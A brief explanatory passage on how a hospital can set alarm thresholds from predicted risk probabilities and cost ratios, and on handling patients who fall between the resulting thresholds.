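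Often the hospital doesn't need one rule for every patient. If the probabilities are accurate, a ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 20% and a ratio of 12 gives about 7.7%. Every ratio in this range leads to an alarm for a patient at 30% and no alarm for one at 3%. The choice of ratio matters only for patients between 7.7% and 20%, and the hospital could give them another blood test or ask them how they feel about the two risks. This works well if few patients fall in that range. If the hospital had to allow for the former patients' ratio of 99, the range would be 1% to 20%, and the extra tests might cost more than choosing the wrong threshold.
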